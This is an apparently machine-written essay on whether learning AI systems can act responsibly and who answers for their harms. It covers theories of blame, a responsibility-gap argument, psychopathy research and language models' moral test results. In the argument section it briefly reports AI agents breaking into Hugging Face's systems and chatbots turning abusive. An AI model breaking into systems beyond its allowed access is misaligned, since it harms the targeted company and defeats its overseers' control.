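# Can AI systems that learn and behave unpredictably act responsibly, and who answers for what they do?

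## What it means to act responsibly, and the argument about machines that learn

Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can act responsibly, and which people answer for the harm it causes. Both questions also arise in law and engineering. They became more pressing once developers began to build most AI systems by machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data instead of following rules written by hand.

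The people with most at stake are those who get hurt. Suppose a hospital uses AI software that recommends treatments, a doctor follows a wrong recommendation, and a patient suffers lasting damage. The patient will probably want an explanation, perhaps an apology, and very likely money, and somebody has to provide them. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, calls people who are owed an answer the "patients" of responsibility and argues that they have a claim to be given reasons for what happened. Now suppose the doctor says she had no way to check the software, the hospital says it relied on the manufacturer, and the manufacturer says the software learned its behaviour from data and no engineer could have foreseen this recommendation. If all three excuses are valid, the patient bears the damage and nobody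 answers for it.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

People use "responsible" for at least four different things, and it is easy to establish one of them and believe one has established another.

Sometimes "responsible" means only that something caused the harm, as when a storm is responsible for a shipwreck. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) require only that an actor be a cause, not the only or the main one. They borrow a test from legal theory, on which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The software's wrong recommendation meets this test, as does the doctor's decision to follow it and, probably, the manufacturer's choice of data.

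Acting responsibly, by contrast, means acting with care for what one's action may do to others. This sense of responsibility is forward-looking and concerns conduct. An engineer who tests the software on kinds of patients missing from its data acts responsibly even if the test reveals no problems. Porter and colleagues connect this sense with the duties that come with a role, and with responsibility as a virtue, a settled habit of care for others that goes beyond any list of duties.

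Being morally responsible concerns what someone has already done. A person is morally responsible for an action if others can fairly praise or blame her for it. The action must be her own doing, so that it makes sense to ask for her reasons. To deserve blame, she must also have fallen short of a duty or of the care that people owe each other. The doctor's prescription is her own doing, but whether she deserves blame for it depends on how she came to write it.

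Finally, owing compensation is a matter of law. In common-law countries, injured people usually seek compensation for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. The injured person has to show that the other party owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Under strict liability, a party must pay whether or not it was at fault. Employers can also owe compensation for wrongs their employees commit.

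Someone must ordinarily have caused a harm to be blamed or held liable for it, but causing it is not enough for either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but that doesn't mean they are to blame. A manufacturer that took every precaution may still owe compensation under a strict liability rule, while a reckless one may be lucky and harm nobody.

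### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, most theorists accept at least two conditions for blame to be fair. The control condition requires that the agent could direct what happened. The knowledge condition requires that the agent knew, or should have known, what it was doing and what could follow.

Both conditions go back to Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, who held that praise and blame belong to voluntary actions and that force and ignorance make an action involuntary. A man whom the wind carries off has not gone anywhere voluntarily, because the source of the movement lies outside him and he contributes nothing. Ignorance excuses when it concerns the particular circumstances. One of the examples is a man who meant only to show how a catapult worked and let it off. (Aristotle adds that the man must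 regret it afterwards. Without regret the act is merely "not voluntary".)

Some ignorance is no excuse. In Book 3 of the same work, Aristotle says that penalties are doubled for drunk offenders, who could have avoided getting drunk, and that people are also punished for ignorance caused by their own carelessness. This is the origin of the idea that someone "should have known". It is also an early example of what philosophers now call tracing, which means holding someone responsible for an outcome they could not control at the time because of an earlier choice they did control.

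The most influential modern version of the control condition comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that a responsible agent need not have been able to do otherwise. They require instead that the behaviour come from a process of the agent's own that responds to reasons, meaning that the same process would have produced different behaviour if there had been a strong reason for it. A person under hypnosis fails this test, since the behaviour would have been the same whatever the reasons. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process respond to at least some moral reasons.

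People who build or use machines mostly control them indirectly. The manufacturer decides what to build, what data to use and when to sell. The doctor decides whether to follow the advice. Neither directs the individual recommendation, so a case against either will often rest on tracing.

The knowledge condition has more parts than its name suggests. Fernando Rudy-Hiller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), sets them out with a small accident. John presses a button on a gym wall, which starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and Mary falls and breaks an arm. For John to be to blame, it seems, he must have been aware of four things:

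- what he was doing (starting the treadmill, not switching on a light);
- what made it morally significant;
- what could come of it;
- that he could have done something else.

Philosophers disagree about each item. The dispute over consequences matters most for machines. Some hold that John must have believed that exactly this kind of event, a broken arm, could result. Others think he only needed to believe that someone might get hurt. Many base the requirement on what he could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not he thought about it. If the general belief is enough, a person can answer for a harm that was foreseeable in kind, meaning that people could expect its type and rough frequency, even if no one could say when or how it would occur. For example, a car manufacturer knows that some of its cars will crash, but not who will be driving them.

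John's ignorance may also be his own fault. Perhaps he threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread, or ignored the warning sign above the button. Most philosophers say that such ignorance excuses him only partly or not at all. A stricter group, which includes Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, blames John only if he knew he was doing wrong when he threw the booklet away, or if his ignorance at that point resulted from an earlier act he knew was wrong. On this view, humans are rarely to blame either. A developer who skipped a safety test would be hard to blame unless they knew that skipping it was wrong.

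### The demand for moral understanding

A person can control an action, know all its effects, and still see nothing wrong with it. Aristotle did not count this as an excuse. He wrote that every wicked man is ignorant of what he ought to do, and that people blame him for this ignorance.

Many later philosophers are less sure. The standard example is Susan Wolf's 1987 story of JoJo, the favoured son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up to become one himself. He does what he wants and is content to be the person he is, but his upbringing has left him unable to appreciate that torturing his subjects is wrong. Wolf argues that it may be unfair to hold him responsible. Those who agree usually hold that blame also requires moral competence, the ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations. Their opponents reply that JoJo's cruelty expresses contempt for his victims, whatever he is able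 to appreciate, and that blame is a response to that contempt.

JoJo lacks moral understanding, which is a grasp of why an action is right or wrong, not just the ability to label it correctly. Theories differ on what that grasp consists of, especially on whether it requires feeling as well as thought.

All of this concerns blame. Whether acting responsibly, in the forward-looking sense, also requires moral understanding is a separate question that gets less attention. A guide dog that refuses to lead its owner into traffic appears to act with care. Aristotle held that animals and small children act voluntarily but lack choice, by which he meant action that follows from deliberation. If responsible action has to come from weighing what one owes to others, the dog does not act responsibly, but it may if reliable, careful conduct is enough.

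### How a machine learns

Traditional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A learning system instead computes its output from the input using a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training.

Developers can set the weights from examples. They collect, say, a million medical scans, each with a doctor's diagnosis. The program produces a diagnosis for a scan, and a procedure measures the error and works out how to change each weight slightly to reduce it. The program makes those changes and moves on to the next scan. After enough rounds, its outputs mostly match the doctors' diagnoses and, if things have gone well, do so on new scans too. Another way is trial and error, or reinforcement learning. The program tries out actions, in a game or a simulated street, and receives a score. The procedure then adjusts the weights to make actions that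 led to high scores more likely. Developers choose the examples, the scoring rule and when to stop, but they do not write the resulting rules, so Porter and colleagues call such systems "under-specified".

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it further on good answers and on its own scored attempts. An AI agent is a language model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task over many steps.

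Responsibility depends a lot on when a system stops learning. Some systems keep changing their own rules or parameters after release, while others learn first and are then fixed. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual life of a language model as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Conversations with users don't change the model's weights. A later paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (June 2026), also describes language models as "largely static after their initial deployment" and looks for ways to change that.

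A chatbot's underlying model does not change with every conversation. But calling it "fixed" needs two qualifications, and the second has become a major one.

Companies update their models by training a new version on a mix of old and new material or, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, by adding a thin layer of new weights on top of the old ones. Users may not hear about these updates, since companies disclose little about how often they happen, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for controlling language models after release, points out that behaviour can drift from one general-purpose model to the next even as overall ability improves, and calls for tests against the old behaviour around every change of weights. Still, someone at the company decides to make each update of this kind and has the chance to test the result first.

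The other qualification is memory. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares a language model to a patient with amnesia who cannot form new memories and gets by with notebooks. The model's notebooks are external files. Chatbots now commonly store a summary of past conversations and insert it at the start of the next one. Agents also keep notes on what worked. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), researchers gave agents an external memory of verdicts and corrections from their earlier tasks, without changing any model's weights. With the model Mistral Large, the success rate on a single try rose to 2.6 times that of the same model with an unchanging reference library. Across the study, 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks became solvable.

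Such notes can work as rules. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes agents that revise their own written skills after feedback and retrieve them for later tasks. It also describes how a rule that an agent derived from one family of programming problems can end up, through a shared memory, in its instructions for a quite different family, where it does harm. The agent as a whole, meaning the language model together with its memory, learns in use even though the model alone does not.

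Researchers are getting closer to AI systems that learn by changing their own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) reports experiments in which a language model edits its own parameters. Outside language, industry already needs models that keep up with change. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied five years of maintenance data from the German company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. A model that learned from the data for a new configuration could lose accuracy on the older machines. Methods designed to prevent this reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives.

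### Why the behaviour is hard to predict

"Unpredictable" covers three different troubles, and learning in use accounts for only one of them.

If a system's rules change after release, a test from last month describes only the earlier version. This problem arises with agents whose memory grows and with products whose maker replaces the underlying model.

A system may be opaque because its rules are stored in billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a machine-learning system will typically be opaque even to the expert, who does not know how it identified a particular pattern or even what the pattern is. This opacity comes from learning that may have ended long before release. An opaque system can therefore be stable, in which case test results at least remain valid.

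A system may also be hard to predict because its surroundings are open-ended. A chess program only has to handle chess positions, but a self-driving car has to handle whatever is on the road, and a chatbot has to handle whatever people type, including attempts to make it misbehave. Coeckelbergh adds that software often ends up in a different setting from the one its developers had in mind, as when police use face recognition built for medicine. This kind of unpredictability doesn't depend on learning, since traditional software in a busy enough environment has also surprised its makers.

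A language model with fixed weights and no memory does not change with use, but it is just as opaque as a model that keeps learning, and its environment is just as open-ended. These problems have different remedies. A developer can address change by retesting the system or forbidding the change, and opacity by researching what the weights do. An open-ended environment calls for limits on where people may use the system and what it can access or affect.

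### The argument in six steps

With these distinctions in place, the argument about machines that learn goes as follows:

1. To act responsibly, an agent must understand what its actions mean morally.
2. AI systems have no such understanding.
3. So AI systems cannot act responsibly.
4. People answer for what a machine does only as far as they could control it and foresee what might follow.
5. Learning makes a machine's behaviour unpredictable, so that its makers and users can neither fully control nor fully foresee it.
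6. So makers and users are less responsible for what the machine does, or no one is.

The stronger ending of step 6 is what the philosopher Andreas Matthias in 2004 called a "responsibility gap", a harm that seems to call for blame although nobody can fairly be blamed for it.

Many writers accept only some of these steps. Coeckelbergh assumes without argument that AI systems cannot be responsible, since they lack freedom and consciousness. He concludes that responsibility stays with the humans who develop and use them, though he grants that it can be hard to say which humans. Porter and colleagues also hold that the machine cannot be responsible, but their reason is that it cannot choose to act otherwise, so their argument doesn't depend on moral understanding. They add that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions if it is not to "simply evaporate".

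Steps 1 to 3 are about the machine and steps 4 to 6 are about people, and neither group supports the other. A pocket calculator has no moral understanding, but nobody concludes that its manufacturer is less responsible for a wrong sum. A human employee has moral understanding and is often unpredictable, yet the employer may still have to answer for what the employee does. We could therefore establish how well an AI understands morality and still not know whether its makers are responsible or who should have foreseen what it did.

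Only the claim that *no one* is responsible connects the two groups, because it requires both that the people be excused and that the machine be unfit for blame. Step 3 does not quite establish that the machine is unfit for blame, since it is about acting with care, not being open to blame. The argument also needs the premise that being open to blame, like acting with care, requires moral understanding. The philosophers divided over JoJo disagree about this premise.

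Different cases bear on different steps. Psychopathic offenders test step 1, because they can often say which acts are wrong but seem not to grasp why, and courts and philosophers have had to decide what follows from that. The results of language models on moral tests are evidence about step 2. The 2018 fatal crash of a self-driving Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, bears on step 4, because a human supervisor sat behind the wheel and the dispute was over how much she could control. The clearest example for step 5 is Matthias's own, a lift that keeps learning while people ride in it. Microsoft's Tay and xAI's Grok, two real chatbots that turned abusive, can be used to check whether learning in use made the trouble hard to foresee. So can the OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Step 6 can be tested by asking whether people are less to blame for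 a dishonest task when they hand it to a machine. Two recent laws, from California and the European Union, bear on the same step for financial liability, because legislators had to decide whether a company can owe less when its product acted on its own.

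## Psychopathic offenders: does responsibility require moral understanding?

Psychopathic offenders are the usual human test of step 1, the claim that acting responsibly requires moral understanding, because moral understanding may be all they lack. A sleepwalker lacks control and a nurse who unknowingly gives the wrong drug lacks knowledge, but a psychopathic fraudster may have plenty of both.

Researchers usually identify psychopaths with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist. An assessor scores a person on traits such as superficial charm, habitual lying, impulsiveness and lack of guilt, and the customary threshold is 30 points out of 40. The traits come in degrees, so the threshold is partly a convention. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong says that psychopaths make up under one percent of the general population but commit a very large share of violent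 crime. However, Ramirez points out in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility* that most psychopaths are not killers, and some may never break the law.

The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern diagnosis of psychopathy, compared the condition to colour-blindness. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris quotes Cleckley's description of a patient who "can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands" but has no way of realising that he does not. A colour-blind driver can learn that the top light means stop without seeing red. Many philosophers have argued about whether this lack of understanding excuses psychopaths, but the evidence for it is weaker than they assumed.

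### Moral rules and mere conventions

A habitual liar will say that murder is wrong whether or not he means it, so psychologists wanted a test that goes beyond reciting rules. They found one in research on children. Most children say that if a teacher allowed it, it would be all right to break a school rule about raising a hand before speaking, but not to hit another child. Children as young as three make this distinction. They also tend to see hitting as more serious and to explain that it is wrong because it causes harm. Psychologists call the rule about raising hands "conventional" and the rule against hitting "moral".

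In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave this task to ten men at a secure treatment facility, whom he had identified as psychopaths from their files, and to a comparison group. According to Sackris, six of the ten failed to draw the distinction the way the comparison group did. The psychopaths were also less likely to focus on harm when they explained their answers, according to a summary by the philosopher John Danaher for the think tank IEET. Blair attributed these results to a lack of empathy. Most people learn that hurting others is wrong partly because other people's distress upsets them, and someone who doesn't react this way may learn only a list of prohibitions. A 1997 experiment by Blair and colleagues fits this explanation. They showed pictures to 18 psychopathic men imprisoned for murder or manslaughter and measured their skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal. The men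 responded less than other men to crying faces, but just as much to threatening pictures such as a shark's open mouth.

The 1995 result rests on only six men, though, and their answers don't fit the view that psychopaths think all rules are mere conventions. If they thought so, they should have said that hitting is fine once the teacher permits it. Instead, they insisted that even the conventional rules held whatever anyone in authority said. Blair suggested that they wanted to look reformed, in the hope of early release. This is plausible, but if so, their answers are poor evidence of what they understood. One could just as well conclude from them that psychopaths take every rule to be a moral one.

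Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove the incentive to look good. They gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of wrongful acts and told them that exactly half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. The prisoners had to say which half, so they could not call everything wrong. Their total psychopathy scores no longer predicted how well they did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough data to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

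The philosopher Neil Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, replies that the later study measured something different. Blair asked the men what they themselves thought, whereas the later study, as Levy reads it, asked prisoners to predict what normal people would say, which a person can do without agreeing. An anthropologist may know exactly which acts a village considers taboo without sharing any of its beliefs. Telling the prisoners how many acts belonged in each half also helped them. Levy adds that intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in performance, as one would expect if the prisoners were working out how other people use the word "wrong". Higher scores on one part of the checklist, which covers emotional traits, did go with worse performance.

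According to Levy, a 2010 study of adolescent offenders by Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam found that those with high psychopathy scores could tell which acts people call moral wrongs, but could not reliably do so using the question about authority. Sackris counts this study among the failed replications of Blair's and says that such attempts have failed "without exception". Levy's description of them as partial support seems fairer.

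The task is open to criticism. A rule can be moral even if people can waive it, as boxers do when they give others permission to punch them. A harmful act, such as pinching someone, can also be less serious than blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour. Levy accepts these objections and gives up the claim that the task measures moral capacity as a whole. Together, the two main studies support the narrower conclusion that psychopaths can learn which acts other people condemn, but neither establishes whether they understand why.

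### What later research adds

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies, with 4,376 participants, that used tests other than Blair's. In some, participants judged sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train that will otherwise kill five people. In others, they ranked reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug for a dying wife. The correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was 0.14, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, about 55 out of 100 people with above-average psychopathy would give more atypical answers than the average person, compared with 50 if there were no link. Even that may be an overestimate, since the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones.

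This is good evidence against a gross defect in moral judgment, but it is less informative about offenders, because fewer than a tenth of the participants came from forensic or psychiatric samples. Most of the others were students or members of the public who had filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Marshall and colleagues found no significant difference between types of sample, but they had few groups of offenders to compare. They also followed the usual practice of scoring willingness to push the man as the atypical answer, although many moral philosophers would defend that answer.

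Sackris reports that a 2020 systematic review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues found clinically diagnosed psychopaths "equally capable compared with controls" of making moral judgments. In another paper, Larsen says there is little empirical evidence that psychopaths lack this ability.

Two lines of research suggest that these tests may miss the problem. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything. They found that psychopathy affected judgments about frightening people but hardly affected judgments about injuring them. Levy quotes a rapist who said of his victims, "they are frightened, right? But, you see, I don't really understand it." The man explained that he had been scared himself and hadn't found it unpleasant.

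Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 study, has since worked with collaborators to measure whether words such as "murder" trigger a negative response in prisoners in under a second, too fast for conscious control. The words did so in prisoners low in psychopathy, but the effect was much weaker or absent in those high in psychopathy, who still responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them. This is compatible with the 2012 result, which was about knowing which acts are wrong. But the missing reflex does not establish that they lack understanding. A judge who has tried murder cases for thirty years may no longer flinch at the word and still understand what is wrong with murder.

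More basically, Sackris thinks it makes little sense to say that a person's moral judgment is broken while the rest of their reasoning works, because brain research has found no region devoted to moral judgment. He adds that if psychopaths had weak emotions in general, they should also struggle to choose food or clothes. This reasoning seems hasty, because a person can be hopeless at chess and good at everything else without damage to a brain region devoted to chess. Similarly, someone who had never found other people's distress upsetting might have missed one particular kind of learning.

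Psychopaths might instead understand morality but not care about it. Researchers who hold this view cite a 2010 study by Maaike Cima and colleagues, in which psychopathic offenders judged sacrificial dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy people did. An online study described in *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, suggests that both accounts are partly true. Participants judged either whether an act was acceptable to them personally or whether society would accept it, and psychopathy seemed to affect both their own standards and their grasp of society's.

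Psychopaths are about as good as anyone at saying which acts are wrong, but they probably respond less to other people's distress. Whether this weaker response is a lack of moral understanding depends on whether moral understanding requires feeling, and no experiment can decide that.

### Does a lack of understanding excuse?

Levy mentions a man who conned and robbed vulnerable elderly women and concluded that they "got their money's worth" from his attentions. Suppose he knew the women would be left poor and frightened but never saw this as a reason to stop. Philosophers disagree about whether the women could fairly blame him.

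Fischer and Ravizza's test has two parts, recognising reasons and being able to act on them. The con man passes easily where his own interests are concerned, since he would presumably have stopped if a policeman had walked in. But he must also recognise some moral reasons, a requirement that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rules out holding "non-moral agents" responsible. The test is much less demanding about acting on reasons. Under this test, he is responsible if he saw that the women's suffering counted against robbing them and ignored it, but not if he could not see this at all. The experiments leave open whether he could.

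Some theories would hold Wolf's JoJo, the dictator's son, responsible simply because he acts on values he fully endorses. Wolf thinks that a responsible person must also be able to form values in the light of what is true and good, which JoJo cannot do. She presents this as what most people would say before they had any theory. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2010) surveyed people, and their answers did not seem to support her. A survey can't show that it is fair to blame JoJo, but this one means that Wolf needs an argument about fairness, not just an appeal to common intuition. The obvious argument is that people should not be blamed for failing to meet a demand they were never able to understand.

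Matthew Talbert rejects that argument. He is an attributionist, meaning that he sees blame as a response to what an action expresses. The con man considered robbing the women, knew what it would do to them and gave their suffering no weight. His action therefore expresses contempt, which the women have good reason to resent, whereas a storm that destroyed their savings would express nothing. On this view, he can be blamed even if he could never have come to see things differently, because the insult lies in how he treated them.

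In reply, Levy accepts, for the sake of argument, that blame responds to the attitudes an action expresses, but denies that psychopaths express the relevant attitude. He argues that people can ignore a moral reason only if they register it. To the con man, a rule against robbing old women is just a fact about what other people object to, as a taboo is to an anthropologist. Levy asks us to imagine a psychopath in a slave-owning society who breaks its rules by not helping to catch a runaway. We would not condemn him for breaking those rules. But Levy says that breaking a real moral rule is no different from the psychopath's own point of view, so he deserves little blame for that either.

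The example supports Levy's view less than he thinks. The two cases may feel alike to the psychopath, but only one has a victim, and Talbert's claim is about what the psychopath is prepared to do to that victim. Their main disagreement is over whether someone can hold a person in contempt without any idea that the person matters. Levy thinks this is impossible. Talbert's view gets some support from the fact that people resent those who never gave them a thought. In most such cases, however, the thoughtless person could have done better, which again raises the question of whether it is fair to blame someone who could not.

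Levy also argues that many psychopaths cannot fully grasp what a person is. A person has plans and a future, and psychopaths are often bad at imagining their own. One prisoner intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, with no qualifications for any of these. If psychopaths don't understand what it is to have a life that someone can ruin, Levy says, they cannot intend that kind of harm. This argument is weaker than his other one, because someone who plans badly can still know that other people have plans. A con man, for example, exploits his victims' hopes. Levy accepts that the argument may not apply to psychopaths who can plan well. He also says that blame should shrink only as far as the impairment goes, which for some offenders might mean no blame at all.

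### Several kinds of responsibility

David Shoemaker responds to this dispute by distinguishing three kinds of responsibility, and he argues that psychopaths have some but not others. An action is attributable to people if it expresses their character. They are answerable for it if it makes sense to ask them why they did it instead of something else. They are accountable for it if others can fairly resent it and demand better. Shoemaker thinks accountability requires an ability to take other people's feelings and interests seriously, which psychopaths seem to lack.

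The con man's cruelty is his own, so his actions are attributable to him. He could probably also explain why he chose those women and not others. But if he can't see their suffering as a reason, it is doubtful that there is any point in demanding that he take it seriously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Talbert and Pamela Hieronymi have both proposed that there may be two kinds of resentment. In the first, we see someone simply as a wrongdoer, while in the second we also think they could have done better. If so, the women could fairly feel the first kind. It is still disputed whether that kind of resentment amounts to blame, and whether it could justify punishment.

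United States courts generally treat psychopaths as criminally responsible, as Marshall and colleagues note. But in many jurisdictions a defendant counts as insane if a mental disorder left them unable to "appreciate" that their conduct was wrong, and Sinnott-Armstrong argues that psychopaths meet this description. He wants courts to find them not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them in secure institutions designed for treatment rather than retribution. Sackris thinks the evidence is far too weak to justify this. He discusses the 2009 death penalty hearing of Brian Dugan, where the neuroscientist Kent Kiehl, another of the 2012 researchers, testified that Dugan's choices were probably not informed by emotion in the normal way. The jury still sentenced Dugan to death.

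### Children and animals

Three-year-olds can tell moral rules from conventional ones, but nobody blames a three-year-old as they would an adult. Being able to identify moral wrongs is therefore not enough for full responsibility. The philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguishes between excusing people and exempting them. We excuse an adult who steps on our foot by accident, but still expect consideration from that adult. Young children are exempt because we cannot reasonably demand the same consideration from them. Strawson says people who wholly lack a moral sense are also exempt, and that we tend to see such a person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

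Children are a poor comparison for psychopaths, however. They also have less self-control than adults and are worse at foreseeing consequences, so their exemption from blame does not show that responsibility requires moral understanding. The exemption also ends gradually. Parents scold a four-year-old mostly to teach, but usually mean it as blame by the time the child is fourteen.

People rarely ask whether an animal is to blame. Owners train a dog that bites, muzzle it or have it put down. They may have to pay for the injury if they knew the dog was dangerous.

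### What each kind of responsibility requires

The case for requiring moral understanding is strongest for accountability. It would be odd to demand that people respect a consideration they can't recognise, and it seems unfair to punish them for failing to. Attributability doesn't require moral understanding, because a cruel action can express a cruel character whether or not the person sees anything wrong with cruelty. Negligence in civil law requires even less. The court asks what a reasonable person would have foreseen and done, so a psychopathic driver who ignores a red light has to pay for the damage like anyone else.

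It is harder to say whether psychopaths can act responsibly, the subject of step 1. Imagine a psychopathic surgeon who does every safety check because a patient's death would end her career. Like the guide dog that keeps its owner out of traffic, she acts responsibly if careful conduct is enough, but not if it has to come from concern for others. This difference matters in practice because she will take precautions only as long as they serve her interests, and she might well skip a check if no one would notice. Moral understanding would give her a reason to do that check anyway, but it would not guarantee that she did, since some people understand morality and don't care.

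Deciding whether a psychopathic offender is responsible does not settle whether anyone else is to blame. In 1962 some boys from a borstal, a kind of youth prison, were staying on an island off the south coast of England. They escaped at night while the officers in charge of them were in bed, and damaged a yacht. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) the House of Lords held that the officers could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care, because this was just the sort of damage to expect if the boys escaped. The officers could be answerable whether or not the boys were guilty. If the boys had been unable to see why other people's property mattered, the officers would have had even more reason to watch them. But if the officers had taken every reasonable precaution, excusing the boys might have left nobody to blame.

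## Language models on moral tests: do they understand consequences?

Cleckley's psychopathic patient could repeat the right words about morality without realising that he did not understand them. One might suspect the same of language models, perhaps with more reason, since they have learned from a great deal of text in which people tell each other what is right and wrong. Step 2 of the argument about machines is that AI systems have no moral understanding. Researchers have tested this in language models in some detail since 2025, with conflicting results.

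### Performance and competence

In recent studies, many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of other people, and even to that of the New York Times ethics columnist. In UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the philosopher Joshua May mentions these studies but thinks they show less than they seem to. "You can perform well but not understand," he says. With Julia Haas and other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, May argued in *Nature* in February 2026 for distinguishing moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable.

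Suppose two models advise a nurse to report a colleague's mistake with a drug. One gives this advice because patients could get hurt, the other because "report it" usually follows "mistake" in the text it learned from. Their answers are the same until the facts change, for example if the colleague has already reported the mistake. As with Fischer and Ravizza's test for people, no single answer can show whether the reasons make a difference, so researchers have to change the reasons and see whether the answer changes.

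Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in doing so. One, the "facsimile problem," is that a correct answer may be a copy, because language models have been trained on most of the moral tests that psychologists and philosophers devised for humans, along with commentary on the answers. The researchers therefore want new questions to which the familiar answer is wrong. In one of their examples, a man is both father and half-brother to a child conceived by artificial insemination, presumably because his own father donated the sperm. A model that relies on resemblance to familiar cases might condemn this as incest.

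They call the next difficulty "moral multidimensionality", meaning that whether an act is wrong depends on many details at once. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when it keeps a birthday party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. A good test would vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details within the same question. It would also vary the wording and format, because these can change a model's answer even when the moral question stays the same. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

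The last difficulty is pluralism. Moral norms differ between cultures, and UAB Reporter says no clever test can solve this. Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating chatbots as people, describes pluralism within a single model, which can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints, so it is hard to say which, if any, is its own.

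May does not believe current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. More cautiously, he argues that people have been crediting models with moral expertise without a test for it.

### Finding what matters in a case

In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of existing tests, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticize most of them for checking whether a model's judgments match people's. A model could pass such a test by predicting what people will say. Some tests also grade the model's justifications, but according to *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI moral reasoning, they do not check whether the reasoning supports the decision.

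Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided moral competence into five skills: spotting the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, saying why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and noticing what further information is needed. They gave twelve published short stories to six language models and 22 members of the public, and kept the best human answer to each story. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any skill, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five. Its largest lead was in spotting relevant features, and even there the results imply that people would prefer its answer to the human one only about 58 times in 100.

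The relevant facts in a published story are easy to spot, however, because its author has left out irrelevant details and chosen words such as "steal" that signal what is at stake. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote twelve new stories without such words and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did worse than the public at identifying the relevant facts. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win about 41 in 100 comparisons with the public. Models and people did about equally well at explaining why the facts mattered and at reaching a conclusion.

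Kilov and colleagues attribute this reversal to the irrelevant details. But the new stories also could not have been in the models' training data, so the earlier advantage may have come partly from memorisation. Oddly, the professional philosophers whom the team added to the second experiment did no better than lay people. Perhaps philosophers have no special skill at this, or perhaps the judges, whom the team recruited online, could not recognise it, in which case their ratings of the models are also less informative.

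*MoReBench* (2025), a test by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, relies on experts instead. Fifty-three people with a background in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, each naming a point that good reasoning should include or avoid. A language model then checked the step-by-step reasoning of 14 models, itself among them, against these lists, or rubrics. On average the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing one consideration against another. (The paper's text gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%, which do not match the scores it lists for each model.)

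One failure came in a case about the consequences of giving chess students AI tutors. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who rely on the tutor may stop thinking for themselves and so do worse in tournaments. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, identified this risk.

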